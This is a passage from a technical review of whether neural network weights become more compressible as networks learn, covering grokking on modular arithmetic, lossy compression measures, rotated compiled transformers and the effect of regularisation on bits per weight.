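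Exponent statistics also seem to settle early in real language models. Bravo and colleagues built exponent codes from the earliest public checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights during training) of four models with 1 to 2 billion weights. Those codes compressed later checkpoints about as well as codes fitted to each one, although the compression ratio could worsen as training went on.

The starting distribution can also determine whether the compressed file grows or shrinks during training. If the weights start uniformly distributed between −1/16 and 1/16, half of them fall in the top exponent band, a quarter in the next, and so on. Their exponent entropy is exactly 2 bits, and a BF16 file compresses to 62.5% of its original size. If training then reshapes the distribution into a bell curve, that figure rises to about 66%, regardless of what the network has learned.

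In two informal observations, training changed the compressibility of a network's weights in opposite directions. A student working on a bachelor's thesis noticed that the compressed file of one network, which had started from standard normal weights, shrank from 19.5 to 18.0 MB after a day of training. The student attributed this to the weights becoming more structured as the network gets smarter. In a notebook of Wolfram Language experiments, the weights of small networks became less compressible under gzip as the networks learned a step function and a sine curve. The notebook describes this as a gain in information.

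Both explanations are plausible, but they cannot both be general rules. The starting values may account for much of the difference. The smallest Wolfram networks have 106 parameters, of which 21 are biases, the constants added to each unit's sum. Biases usually start at zero. If these did, about a fifth of the numbers in the file began as zeros, and training replaced them with strings of digits. A file that starts as normal random draws has no zeros to replace. Neither observation included a control that would test this.

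### Comparing a network with its own starting weights

The obvious way to correct for the starting weights is to divide the trained network's compressed size by theirs, using the same compressor and number format. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues do something similar, but their baseline is an equally large set of random weights. They round each weight to a few bits and separate the bits by position, so that the leading bits of all weights form one grid, the next bits another, and so on. They cut each grid into 4-by-4 blocks and look up each block's estimated complexity in a table compiled from simulations of small computing machines. If a block recurs, they add its complexity only once, plus a small amount that depends on the number of repeats.

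By this measure, image classifiers trained on more examples became both more accurate and simpler relative to random weights, while the gzipped size of the same weights did not track learning. The simplification was confined to the leading bits. In five classifiers with weights rounded to 16 bits, only about the top five bit positions differed clearly from random.

A baseline of random weights corrects for the number format and the size of the network, but it leaves the starting noise in the trained file. For the transformers with frozen middle layers, the ratio of trained to starting compressed size would be close to 1, as if they had learned nothing. Compressing the difference between the trained and starting weights works much better here, because 99.2% of the differences are exactly zero. This method requires a saved copy of the starting weights or the seed.

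Subtracting the starting weights can also make a layer harder to compress. If training has erased those weights and left a perfectly regular matrix, such as the rotation blocks described earlier, subtracting them puts randomness back in. A sensible encoder would compress each layer with and without the subtraction and keep the shorter result, using one extra bit per layer to record the choice. In most trained networks, neither version will be clean, because the random order of the training examples also adds noise. Rounding away digits that do not affect the loss, as some experiments on modular arithmetic do, removes noise from both the starting weights and the example order without needing the seed.

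The compressed size of a network's weights can fall from its starting value for reasons other than learning. In Hariri's experiments, the optimiser alone moved exponent entropy by several tenths of a bit in either direction. Training a second network from the same starting weights, with the same optimiser but randomly shuffled labels, could help separate the optimiser's effect from that of learning the task. Any fall in size that also occurred in the second network could not be evidence of an algorithm for the real task.

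## Modular arithmetic networks that become more compressible as they generalise

The best evidence for the compression argument comes from small networks that learn modular arithmetic. General-purpose compressors like ZIP give almost the same file size for these networks throughout training. But if a compressor first discards detail that doesn't affect the loss, the file becomes much smaller once the network can answer questions it has never seen. Researchers also know which algorithm some of the modular addition networks use, because they found it in the weights by methods other than compression.

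### The task and the algorithm

The network receives two numbers, a and b, and must output (a + b) mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by a prime number p. With p = 113 there are 12,769 possible pairs. A typical experiment trains on 20 or 30% of them and keeps the rest for testing. The network soon gets every training pair right but still fails on almost all the others, which suggests that it has memorised the answers. If training continues, test accuracy eventually climbs to 100%, often quite suddenly. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

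In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that small transformers that have grokked modular addition carry it out as rotation. On a circle divided into 113 steps of about 3.19 degrees, the number 100 sits at 318.6 degrees and 30 at 95.6 degrees. Adding the angles gives 414.2 degrees, which is one full turn plus 54.2 degrees. That is the position of 17, which equals 130 − 113.

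*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the calculation in steps. Let ω = 2πk/113, where the frequency k is the whole number of times that the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle.

1. The embedding converts a into cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), and does the same for b.
2. The middle layers multiply these values and combine the products. For example, cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb), and a similar identity gives the sine.
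3. For every possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(ω(a + b − c)). This equals 1 for the right answer and less than 1 for every other.

The network repeats this at several frequencies and adds the scores. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, barely below the right answer. A wrong answer close to the right one at one frequency is usually far from it at another, so adding the scores separates right from wrong answers much better.

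Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by examining the weights and the activations (the values that units pass to each other), and by removing selected frequencies from the network's internal signals. If the network adds by rotation, removing the frequencies it uses should ruin its answers, while removing the others should do little harm.

They also divided training into three phases: memorisation, formation of the rotation circuit, and cleanup, when the memorised material disappears. According to the summary in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the parts of the general algorithm form before the sudden improvement on test questions. Until cleanup, noise from leftover memorisation spoils the algorithm's answers. If the compression argument is right, the description of the weights should get longer while the network memorises and shorter during cleanup.

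### Removing what the loss does not need

*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) tested this on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. When the researchers compressed the raw weights with bzip2, a general-purpose program, the file size barely changed during training. Most of the file was noise from the starting weights and the training process. No general procedure can remove this noise, because no algorithm can always determine whether information is random.

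Their solution is to let the loss determine what can go. They accept a simplified set of weights θ̂ in place of the original weights θ if

|L(θ) − L(θ̂)| < ε

where L is the loss on the training examples and ε is the tolerance. It does not matter how far the weights themselves move. JPEG works in a similar way when it drops fine detail that people hardly notice in a photograph.

DeMoss and colleagues use ε = 1 for most of their results, which is a generous tolerance. A loss of 1 nat corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 37%, so the simplified version of a perfect network can be much less certain than the original. For comparison, a network that guesses evenly among 113 answers has a loss of 4.7 nats. When the researchers tried other tolerances, looser ones gave smaller files, but the pattern over training stayed the same.

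The procedure simplifies the weights in two ways before running bzip2. One is low-rank approximation. Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each a column of numbers multiplied by a row, and ranks them by strength. The procedure keeps the strongest patterns until their strengths add up to a chosen share τ of the total. Storing r patterns from an m × n matrix takes r(m + n) numbers instead of mn, and the procedure uses this form only if it is shorter. The other simplification rounds every remaining number to the nearest multiple of a step size Δ. A search program tries many combinations of τ and Δ, rejects those that change the loss too much, and records the smallest compressed file.

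Low-rank approximation suits the rotation algorithm because each frequency needs only two patterns in the embedding, one for the cosine and one for the sine. The embedding in these networks has 113 rows for the numbers and 128 columns, or 14,464 weights. If a network used five frequencies and nothing else, ten patterns would reproduce the whole matrix and could be stored as 2,410 numbers. A one-line formula could generate 1,130 of those numbers, which are cosines and sines, but bzip2 would not reduce them to that formula. The network therefore compresses well because the algorithm makes the matrix low-rank, even though the compressor does not detect the rotation itself.

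### Complexity rises, then falls

DeMoss and colleagues used one-layer transformers for addition and multiplication and two-layer transformers for subtraction and division. They compared networks without regularisation, networks with weight decay alone, and networks with their own regulariser, which combines weight decay, random noise added to the weights at every step, and a penalty on effective rank, a measure of how many patterns a matrix really uses. All the regularised networks grokked, and none of the unregularised ones did. The main results are averages over six random seeds.

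On all four tasks, the complexity of networks trained with the new regulariser rose as they memorised the training examples and fell as they generalised. Without regularisation, complexity rose and then generally stayed high, and the networks never generalised. Effective rank fell in the regularised networks but stayed close to the maximum in the unregularised ones.

Complexity starts low even though the starting weights are random, probably because the tolerance allows the procedure to discard almost everything in them. An untrained network does little better than guessing, and a network with all its weights at zero guesses equally well. In this respect the measure is a clear improvement on ZIP, which treats all random digits alike, whether or not they matter.

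According to DeMoss and colleagues, their method compresses networks 30 to 40 times better than naive approaches. A one-layer network with their settings has roughly 225,000 weights, or 900 KB in FP32. If that gain applies to it, its compressed file would be between 19 and 30 KB. The complete table of answers modulo 113 takes only 11 KB, so the compressed size would not prove that the network computes something simpler than an arbitrary table.

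The same problem affects the generalisation bound that they take from earlier work:

error on new examples ≤ training error + √[(K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here K is the network's Kolmogorov complexity (in practice, its compressed size is used instead), n is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. For addition, 20% of the table gives 2,554 examples, so the square root is below 1 only if K is less than about 5,100 bits, or 640 bytes. None of the networks compressed to a small enough size for the bound to rule out an error rate of 100%. DeMoss and colleagues attribute this to small datasets and networks with far more weights than they need. Their regulariser gave the best bounds of the three conditions, but bounds this loose cannot explain why a network generalises.

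The evidence therefore lies in how compressibility changes over training, and whether that change is visible depends on the compressor. When DeMoss and colleagues left out low-rank approximation and only rounded the weights, the compressed files were about twice as large. The rise and fall in file size was still visible with their own regulariser. With weight decay alone, it was no longer visible for addition and subtraction, although those networks had also generalised. Someone who had tried only rounding might have concluded that grokking on these tasks does not make networks simpler.

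### Other measures of the same change

Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, measure a network's complexity by estimating how many separate linear rules it uses, without compressing any weights. They call this measure the linear mapping number. For each pair of inputs, they check whether the network's outputs change along a straight line as the input moves in a straight line from one to the other. A straight response scores 1, and a symmetrical curve such as a parabola scores 0. They arrange the scores for all pairs in a matrix and calculate an entropy S from its eigenvalues. The linear mapping number is 2^S. If the inputs fall into c equally large groups, with straight responses within each group and no linear relation between groups, the number is c.

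A network that learned addition modulo 31 finished memorising after about 200 steps and finished generalising after about 7,600. Between those points, its linear mapping number fell steadily, roughly in proportion to the test loss. The fall was clear only when the number was measured from the first hidden layer, and the same layer was used for the other tasks.

One of those tasks was XOR on five-digit binary numbers, which outputs a 1 wherever the two digits differ. On this task, the number rose again for a while after the network had generalised, with turning points at 15 and 20. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network first treated the digit pairs (0,1) and (1,0) as one case, which gives three cases for each of the five digits, and later as two, which gives four. They left inspecting the network's mechanism for future work. If they are right, a network can become more complex by this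 measure while its answers stay correct.

The linear mapping number depends only on the network's responses, so it isn't changed by random digits in weights that have no effect, such as those of the useless units described earlier. It is therefore a poor test of whether the weight file is compressible, but a better test of whether the computation has become simpler. It too can be low in a network that has learned nothing, because these networks are almost linear before training.

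Several other groups use the block method described earlier, which looks up small patterns of bits in a table of estimated complexities. Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, applied it to small classifiers of handwritten digits whose weights store only a sign, positive or negative. They did not study grokking. Across 200 training runs for each of five network sizes, complexity fell along with the training loss. For a medium-sized network, the correlation between complexity and loss was 0.90 to 0.92, compared with 0.69 to 0.74 for the entropy of the same blocks.

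Bakhtiarifard and colleagues included a grokking experiment in their study of weights with more than one bit. Their fully connected network learned addition modulo 97 from half of the table, with three random seeds. It fitted the training examples within a few epochs (passes through the data), but its loss on the other half took about 1,000 epochs to reach zero. Complexity stayed high until then and continued to fall afterwards. Complexity rose in an image classifier that began to overfit.

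Their scores are sensitive to a few extreme weights. Before rounding, they clip the most extreme 0.1% of weights to a maximum or minimum value. Across 100 trained image models, the median complexity of the leading bit was 89% of that of random weights with clipping and 35% without it. Without clipping, a few very large weights stretch the range and leave most of the others on a small number of rounding levels. A comparison between two networks could therefore reflect how many outliers each has.

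In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026; not the group behind the 2017 random-label experiment) tried to rule out the size of the weights as an explanation for the drop in complexity. They sorted each layer's weights into four equally large groups, from lowest to highest, and applied the block method to the group numbers alone. Shrinking all the weights in a layer by the same factor does not change these numbers. Complexity still dropped sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, when test accuracy jumped.

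Shuffling the weights of a network that had generalised returned its complexity almost to the starting level. So this measure depends on how the weights are arranged, unlike the compressed size of the language model's exponents. However, the arrangement includes horizontal and vertical bands, which could appear if weight decay shrank the weights of some units much more than others. Sorting the weights into groups removes only the effect of uniform shrinkage.

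Zhang and colleagues report that the middle layers simplify most and that the layers which simplify most contribute most to the answer. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the network can skip many of its middle layers with almost no loss of accuracy. A two-layer network shows a similar drop in complexity, which at least makes it unlikely that unused layers account for the whole effect.

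| Study | What the measure uses | Networks | When complexity falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeMoss and colleagues | File size after low-rank approximation and rounding | Transformers with one or two layers, four operations modulo 113 | As the network generalises |
| Liu and colleagues | Straightness of the responses between inputs | Three-layer fully connected networks, addition modulo 31 and two other tasks | Between memorisation and generalisation |
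| Bakhtiarifard and colleagues | Blocks of bits, one bit position at a time | Two-layer fully connected network, addition modulo 97 | Once validation loss reaches zero |
| Zhang and colleagues | Blocks of weights sorted into four groups | Transformers with 48 and 2 layers, four operations modulo 97 | During the jump in test accuracy |
| Sakabe and colleagues | Blocks of positive and negative signs | Digit classifiers with binary weights | As training loss falls |

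In the four grokking studies, networks that generalise end up simpler than they were when they had only memorised. The measures differ at the start of training, when the block method gives random weights a high score and the other two give an untrained network a low one. They also differ in timing, though differences in architecture and training settings may explain some of that. A measure that falls only after validation loss has reached zero can't be used to predict that a network is about to generalise.

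### The algorithm or the regulariser

These results suggest that the weights of networks known to use a clean algorithm do become more compressible, provided that the compressor can remove noise and exploit low rank. There is much less support for inferring a clean algorithm from compressible weights. DeMoss and colleagues did not reverse-engineer the networks they compressed. Their addition networks probably use the rotation algorithm, but the evidence for this is Nanda and colleagues' analysis of similar networks, which were also small transformers trained with strong weight decay. A network with equally low rank but a quite different procedure could have the same compressed size. Networks that have learned the same features can also differ in compressibility.

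The fully connected networks illustrate this uncertainty. They have no attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that networks without attention can add with algorithms that do not use the trigonometric identities. The complexity of such networks also falls, but this does not indicate which algorithm they have learned. The fall suggests that they have stopped relying on memorised answers, which their accuracy on test questions already showed.

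Regularisation makes the evidence harder to interpret. Weight decay limits the range of each weight, noise limits its useful precision, and the rank penalty favours matrices that low-rank approximation can compress. All three therefore reduce the compressed size directly. They also help cause generalisation, since the same networks never generalised without regularisation. Comparing regularised and unregularised networks therefore cannot show whether the weights became compressible because the network learned an algorithm or because of the regulariser's direct effect.

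The timing offers a little evidence about why complexity falls. The regulariser has the same strength throughout training, yet complexity rises first and falls only later, so something about the solution must have changed. A plausible explanation is that memorised answers need detailed weights, and the regulariser cannot remove that detail without raising the loss. Once the rotation circuit can answer the training questions, the detail becomes unnecessary and the regulariser removes it. This fits the cleanup phase and the hypothesis in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that only the memorising and generalising circuits matter for the loss in modular addition. On this account, complexity falls only if the network has a general algorithm and a regulariser removes the memorised solution.

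The control proposed earlier for the optimiser, a second network trained on shuffled answers, would also separate the algorithm's effect from the regulariser's if both networks had exactly the same regularisation. The second network's complexity could fall even though it had no rule to find. By the counting argument, 2,554 random answers almost always need about 17,400 bits, or 2.2 KB, which is far enough below the estimated 19 to 30 KB to leave a memorising network plenty of room to shrink. The second network would also have to fit the shuffled answers, because if the regulariser were too strong for that, a small file would be no more informative than a file full of zeros.

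Zhang and colleagues trained networks on random labels and found that complexity stayed high, which supports the idea that complexity falls because a network learns an algorithm. The result is convincing only if those networks fitted their labels and had the same weight decay as the ones that grokked (the main experiments used both 0 and 1). Sakabe and colleagues ran a similar control with random inputs and labels, and their measure of complexity fell as the network memorised them, even though there was no pattern to learn. The correlation between complexity and training loss was 0.72 to 0.77, which is substantial but lower than the 0.90 to 0.92 for real digits in a network of the same size.

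The opposite control would be a network that generalises without any regularisation. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* reports that training on a larger share of the table makes grokking faster and easier, so a network trained on 80 or 90% of the table might do this. If interventions confirmed that the network used rotation but its compressed size stayed high, the small files in the other experiments would be due more to the regulariser than to the algorithm.

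## The same algorithm in weights that do not compress

A network can implement a clean algorithm with weights that ZIP and pruning can hardly shrink. We can show this without training, using a network with a known algorithm and a few matrix multiplications. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) provides a compiler that produces such networks. It turns short programs into transformer weights, so the algorithm is known from the program. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what transformer layers can do. Some operations work on each input position separately, and others move information between positions.

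One of the programs computes, at every position in a string, the fraction of symbols so far that are "x". For "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network's layers share a residual stream, a list of numbers at each position that every layer reads from and adds its results to. The compiler reserves separate coordinates for each variable. This program needs 14 coordinates. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the current symbol is "x", and one holds the running fraction. One layer fills in the "x" coordinate, and a later layer averages it over the positions so far to get the fraction. Each layer uses only a few coordinates, so most of its weights are zero.

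### Rotating the coordinates

Now take a random orthogonal matrix Q. Multiplying a list of numbers by Q rotates it (or reflects it) without changing its length, and multiplying by the transpose Qᵀ undoes this. Replace the network's matrices as follows:

- the embedding E, which starts the stream, becomes EQ
- every matrix W that writes to the stream becomes WQ
- every matrix R that reads from the stream becomes QᵀR
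- the output matrix H becomes QᵀH

The residual stream now holds xQ instead of x. The next layer computes xQQᵀR, which equals xR, the same result as before. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove that the whole transformer gives the same output after such a change.

In the compiled network, a unit that wrote only to the "x" coordinate had one non-zero outgoing weight. After the rotation, it has 14. The attention layer reads the variable using the same 14 numbers, whose squares add up to 1, so it recovers the original value. The algorithm still passes the intervention test, but to delete the variable, a researcher now removes the part of the stream that lies along the direction given by those 14 numbers, instead of setting one coordinate to zero.

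With 512 coordinates, a random rotation turns a row with one non-zero weight into a row with 512. The entries of a random rotation this large are close to normally distributed, so coding the exponents of such rows in BF16 would shrink the rows only to about 66% of their original size, the same as for noise. But rows of zeros stay zero and identical rows stay identical, so a compiled network with many idle parts would still compress somewhat.

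The rotation has to cancel before any step that treats the coordinates differently. ReLU causes no problem because it acts on units inside a layer, after Qᵀ has undone the rotation. Normalisation between layers can cause a problem, but Tracr's networks don't use it. RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, divides the list by its length, which a rotation preserves. *QuaRot* (2024) notes that if RMSNorm also has a scale factor for each coordinate, those factors must first be moved into the neighbouring weights. LayerNorm, an older form, subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid the problem by building the subtraction into the preceding matrices. On a computer, the two networks agree only up to rounding.

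### How much noise a rotation adds

A rotation of d coordinates has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, because its d² matrix entries must satisfy d(d + 1)/2 conditions on lengths and right angles. That is 91 parameters for 14 coordinates and 130,816 for 512. At 16 bits each, the larger rotation can add 262 KB of random digits to a network whose source program is a few lines long. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that extra rotations inside the attention layers and a reordering of the units in the other layers also leave the output unchanged, so they can add more. The order of 2,048 units alone can add about 2.4 KB.

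These amounts are small compared with the file. A typical transformer layer with 512 coordinates has about 3.1 million weights, so the rotation's parameters come to about 4% of a single layer. The compiled program and Q together are therefore still a short description of the rotated weights, and an even shorter one if a seeded generator produced Q. As with the blocks that rotate by 1, 2 and 3 radians, the weights have structure that ZIP does not detect.

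Low-rank approximation avoids this weakness because rotating a matrix does not change its singular values, which are the strengths of its component patterns. The procedure that DeMoss and colleagues used on modular arithmetic would find the same rank before and after the rotation, although rounding and bzip2 might do worse on the rotated patterns. The rotation would hurt pruning most, since pruning relies on many individual weights being close to zero.

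Lossy compression can also change the algorithm, even when the loss stays within a set tolerance. Lindner and colleagues trained a projection of the residual stream into fewer coordinates and kept all other weights fixed. For the "x" program, six coordinates worked about as well as the original 14. For a program that sorts numbers, the compressed network was almost perfectly accurate, but the similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones stayed around 0.8, where 1 would be a match. The compiled network had a separate coordinate for each possible target position, while the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single number.

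Compiled weights are unlike trained ones, and training does not rotate weights at random. However, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a method that translates compiled programs into transformers with the weight distribution of trained networks. Two studies look for a similar mismatch between algorithm and compressibility in trained networks.

### The same features by two training routes

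In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compare networks that grok with networks that learn steadily. They switch between the two by multiplying the starting weights by a constant. Larger starting weights make a network more likely to memorise first and generalise later. The researchers keep the data, architecture and weight decay the same, which avoids comparing regularised networks with unregularised ones.

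One task is addition modulo 113, for which a fully connected network with 174,193 parameters is trained on 70% of the addition table. The other uses the Ising model from physics, in which each site of a grid holds a spin that points up or down. The network has to decide whether a 16-by-16 grid is in the ordered or the disordered phase. Manning-Coe and colleagues chose examples where it helps to track the energy, which depends on how many neighbouring spins point in opposite directions.

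The two routes led to much the same features. On the Ising task, units in the final layer tracked the energy almost perfectly in both cases, though in three grokked runs some units tracked the overall balance of up and down spins instead. For addition, the researchers split each hidden unit's weights into waves of different frequencies and calculated the inverse participation ratio, which is the sum of the fourth powers of the wave strengths divided by the square of the sum of their squares. The ratio is 1 for a single wave, 1/2 for an equal sine and cosine, and close to 0 for weights spread over many frequencies. It averaged 0.43 in the grokked networks and 0.53 in the others. Both kinds of network therefore use waves, as the rotation algorithm requires, but this does not show that they combine the waves in the same way.

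To measure compressibility, the researchers set the smallest fraction p of the weights in each layer to zero and record the test accuracy a(p). They then calculate

a = ∫ a(p) dp, c = 1/(1 − a)

where the integral runs from p = 0 to p = 1. If a network stayed perfect until 80% of its weights were gone and then failed completely, a would be 0.8 and c would be 5. The inverse, 1/c, is 20% in this case and plays the role of a compression ratio, though it ignores the cost of recording which weights survive.

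The grokked addition networks were all about equally compressible, whatever the scale of their starting weights. Among the steadily trained ones, smaller starting weights gave more compressible networks with a higher training loss. Compressibility had no relation to test loss, and it did not follow the local learning coefficient. This coefficient measures how fast the volume of nearby low-loss weight settings shrinks as the loss tolerance tightens, and it is lower for simpler solutions. The effect of starting scale vanished when each training step used 200 examples instead of 64, and it never appeared on the Ising task. So networks with similar features can differ in compressibility, but only under some training settings.

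The most extreme case needed ten times the weight decay. Manning-Coe and colleagues could then cut 95% of the weights for a 5% drop in accuracy, and c reached 25, a ratio of 4%. At the same weight decay, doubling the starting scale produced a network that needed about 32% of its weights to reach 95% accuracy. Even the more compressible network would take about 41 KB to store, almost four times the size of the complete addition table, if each surviving weight takes 32 bits and an ideal code records their positions.

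This case is weak evidence about a shared algorithm, because the inverse participation ratio fell by nearly a factor of ten. Manning-Coe and colleagues conclude that the wave representation was breaking down, and a weight decay 30% higher stopped the network from learning at all. However, the average ratio counts every unit equally, however small its weights. Random weights score only about 0.01 to 0.03, so if nine in ten units had shrunk to unused noise and the rest kept clean waves, the average would also have fallen sharply, to about 0.06 or 0.07. The algorithm would then have survived in a few units, and the pruned network would support the compression argument. Measuring the ratio only for the units that survive pruning would help decide between these two explanations.

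Pruning is also a poor way to detect waves, because it removes weights near zero and a wave has few of them. A wave over the numbers 0 to 112 has 113 weights, but its frequency, strength and phase describe it completely, so a compressor that converted the weights to frequencies would need only a few numbers for each unit. Compressibility in the addition networks fits this explanation. It peaked just after generalisation, at 50 to 67% above its final level, and then fell while the waves became cleaner.

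### Simple training path, full-rank matrices

In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu (2025) makes the stronger claim that a learned algorithm lies in the relations between weight matrices, so compressing each matrix separately destroys it. Xu trained transformers to compute x + y, x × y and x² + y² at once, all modulo 97. Each task had its own final layer and shared all the others. The networks grokked in all 15 combinations of three network sizes and five strengths of weight decay.

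Xu then tried to rebuild each trained network from a simplified version of its weight changes (final values minus starting values). One method applies singular value decomposition to each matrix of changes and keeps only the strongest patterns. The other uses copies of the weights saved throughout training to find the few directions along which the whole network moved. The table gives average accuracy on the three tasks for the weakest and strongest weight decay.

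| Parameters | Weight decay | 64 patterns per matrix | 5 training directions | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 315,000 | 0.1 | 67% | 97% | 99% |
| 315,000 | 1.0 | 4% | 97% | 99% |
| 580,000 | 0.1 | 87% | 95% | 99% |
| 580,000 | 1.0 | 3% | 99% | 99% |
| 2.2 million | 0.1 | 74% | 97% | 99% |
| 2.2 million | 1.0 | 8% | 99% | 99% |

In the two smaller networks, 64 patterns are half the maximum of 128. Capturing 90% of the squared size of the changes took, on average, 44 to 52% of a matrix's patterns, and capturing 99% took 77 to 80%. Xu concludes that the training path is simple while every matrix is effectively full-rank.

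These numbers are close to what random noise would produce. By the standard formula for large square matrices of independent normal numbers, 51% of the patterns capture 90% of the squared size, and 77% capture 99%. But capturing the same share of noise would take somewhat more patterns in matrices that are not square, and Xu reports that 50 patterns captured about 88%, compared with about 80% for noise in a square matrix. So the changes probably combine some strong patterns with a lot of randomness.

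The starting weights could supply that randomness. In the usual implementation, Xu's settings make weight decay remove between 0.01% and 0.1% of each weight per step. The smallest network trained for about 157,000 steps at the weakest setting and 25,000 at the strongest. Either is enough to shrink an unused starting weight to less than a millionth of its value. Subtracting the starting weights would then put their randomness back in with the sign reversed, as in the erased layers described earlier.

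Even if a final matrix consisted of only ten patterns, its change from the random initial weights would still be full-rank, and keeping 64 of the change's patterns would cancel only part of those initial weights. The rebuilt network would combine the learned algorithm with leftover noise, and could fail even though its final weights were highly compressible. Stronger weight decay would usually make the learned weights smaller, so this noise would disrupt them more easily, which fits the sharp fall in accuracy in the table. The direct test is to truncate the final matrices themselves, which DeMoss and colleagues did successfully with networks trained on single tasks.

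The training directions succeed for a similar reason. Shrinking all the starting weights together moves the network along one direction in the space of weights, so one component can remove noise that would take a full set of patterns in every matrix to remove. But five directions are not a compact description, because each contains a number for every weight it rebuilds. In the smallest network that is about 265,000 numbers per direction, or over 1.3 million for five. The total change in the weights over training is a single direction that rebuilds the network exactly, and storing it takes as much space as storing the weights.

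Xu also looked for relations between matrices by flattening each matrix of changes into one long row, stacking the rows and decomposing the result. Keeping half of the patterns gave 1 to 11% accuracy. But this method detects only matrices that resemble each other entry by entry. In the rotated compiled network, a writing matrix WQ and a reading matrix QᵀR are closely related, because the rotations cancel when the matrices are multiplied, yet their entries need not be similar. That network is a clearer example of an algorithm that depends on relations between matrices. Xu's experiments do not establish that the algorithms in grokked networks depend on such relations, and they do not test the suggestion that encoding algorithms this way could explain sudden new abilities in large language models.

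### Letting the compressor choose the coordinates

One reply to the rotated-network example is that a good compressor should try different coordinates. If the aim is only to preserve the function, the compressor doesn't have to store the rotation it finds, because the network computes the same function in the new coordinates. The description then doesn't need the 130,816 extra parameters.

Engineers already use this freedom to shrink language models, and the best coordinates for a network depend on the compression method. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the residual stream to concentrate its variation in as few coordinates as possible, then delete the coordinates that vary least. They removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on a set of standard tasks. *DenoiseRotator* (2025) learns rotations that concentrate the important information in fewer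 weights. With half of the weights pruned, this lowered perplexity in every model family tested. *QuaRot* uses rotations for almost the opposite purpose, to remove extreme values so that 4-bit storage works better.

Finding good coordinates takes a lot of computation. In *ProcrustesGPT*, Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2025) look for rotations that bring weight matrices close to a chosen structured form, such as a sum of Kronecker products, each of which repeats a small block across the matrix at different strengths. Their method alternates between finding the best structured matrices for the current rotation and finding the best rotation for those matrices. With a simple measure of error, the second step has an exact solution. But compressing with that measure damaged the models too much, so they refined the result using the layers' responses to 128 passages of text, which requires a slower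 numerical search. The overall problem is non-convex, so the search can stop at a solution that is not the best one.

Rotations require extra storage again if each block of layers has its own, as in this method. The connections that carry the stream past each block must then convert between coordinate systems, and storing each conversion takes d(d − 1)/2 numbers for a stream with d coordinates. Llama-2 13B has 5,120 coordinates and 80 blocks, so its conversions take about a billion numbers, equal to about 8% of the model's size.

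The gains were modest. Grishina and colleagues removed about 15% of the parameters of Llama-2 13B while perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5.71, compared with 6.60 for the method of Ashkboos and colleagues at a similar size. In a separate test that left the embedding and output matrices unchanged, removing about 37% raised perplexity to at least 10.85. The model may still have a short description, because Grishina and colleagues tried only a few structured forms and their search may have missed better rotations. The rotated compiled network has the same problem. A search for the rotation that makes the most weights zero might recover the original program's coordinates, but if it ended with dense weights, nobody could tell whether the network had no sparse form or the search had missed it.

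## What weight decay and other penalties contribute

Regularisation made the modular arithmetic results hard to interpret, because a penalty can help a network generalise and also directly shorten the description of its weights. The size of this direct effect depends on the kind of penalty and on the compressor.

### How many bits a weight can hold

Suppose a weight can be any multiple of a step size δ between −M and M. It then has 2M/δ + 1 possible values, so it can hold at most

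log₂(2M/δ + 1) ≈ log₂(range / precision)

bits, where the range is 2M and the precision is δ. With M = 1 and δ = 1/128, there are 257 possible values, or about 8 bits. Halving the range saves one bit per weight, and so does doubling the step size. Halving the range and the step size together saves nothing.

A model of a single weight shows how the common penalties act. Let the loss be ½h(w − w*)², where w* is the best value for the weight and h measures how fast the loss rises on either side of it. In the simplest case, weight decay adds ½λw² to the loss, which moves the minimum to

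w = w* · h / (h + λ)

With λ = 0.1, a weight with h = 10 keeps 99% of its best value, while a weight with h = 0.001 keeps 1%. Weight decay therefore mainly shrinks the weights that matter least to the loss, but does not make them exactly zero.

A penalty of λ|w|, known as L1 regularisation, pulls just as hard on a small weight as on a large one. The minimum is exactly zero whenever |w*| is at most λ/h. (Ordinary training steps tend to overshoot and leave such weights very close to zero, so researchers usually remove them with a threshold afterwards.)

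Random noise affects precision instead. If training adds noise with standard deviation σ to the weight, the average loss rises by ½hσ². This favours solutions with a small h, whose weights tolerate coarser rounding. Rounding to steps of about 3.5σ raises the loss by roughly as much as the noise did. With M = 1 and σ = 0.01, that leaves about 59 possible values, or just under 6 bits.

| Training pressure | Effect on the weights | Lossless size of the file | Lossy size |
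|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Lowers the range | About the same if all weights shrink equally, larger if only some do | Smaller if the step size stays fixed |
| L1 penalty | Produces zeros | Smaller once the zeros are exact | Smaller |
| Noise added to the weights | Coarsens the precision the network needs | About the same, since the extra digits stay in the file | Smaller after rounding |
| Rank penalty | Leaves fewer patterns in each matrix | About the same | Smaller after low-rank approximation |
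| Training with rounded weights | Coarsens the stored precision | Smaller | Smaller |

### Smaller weights in a file of the same size

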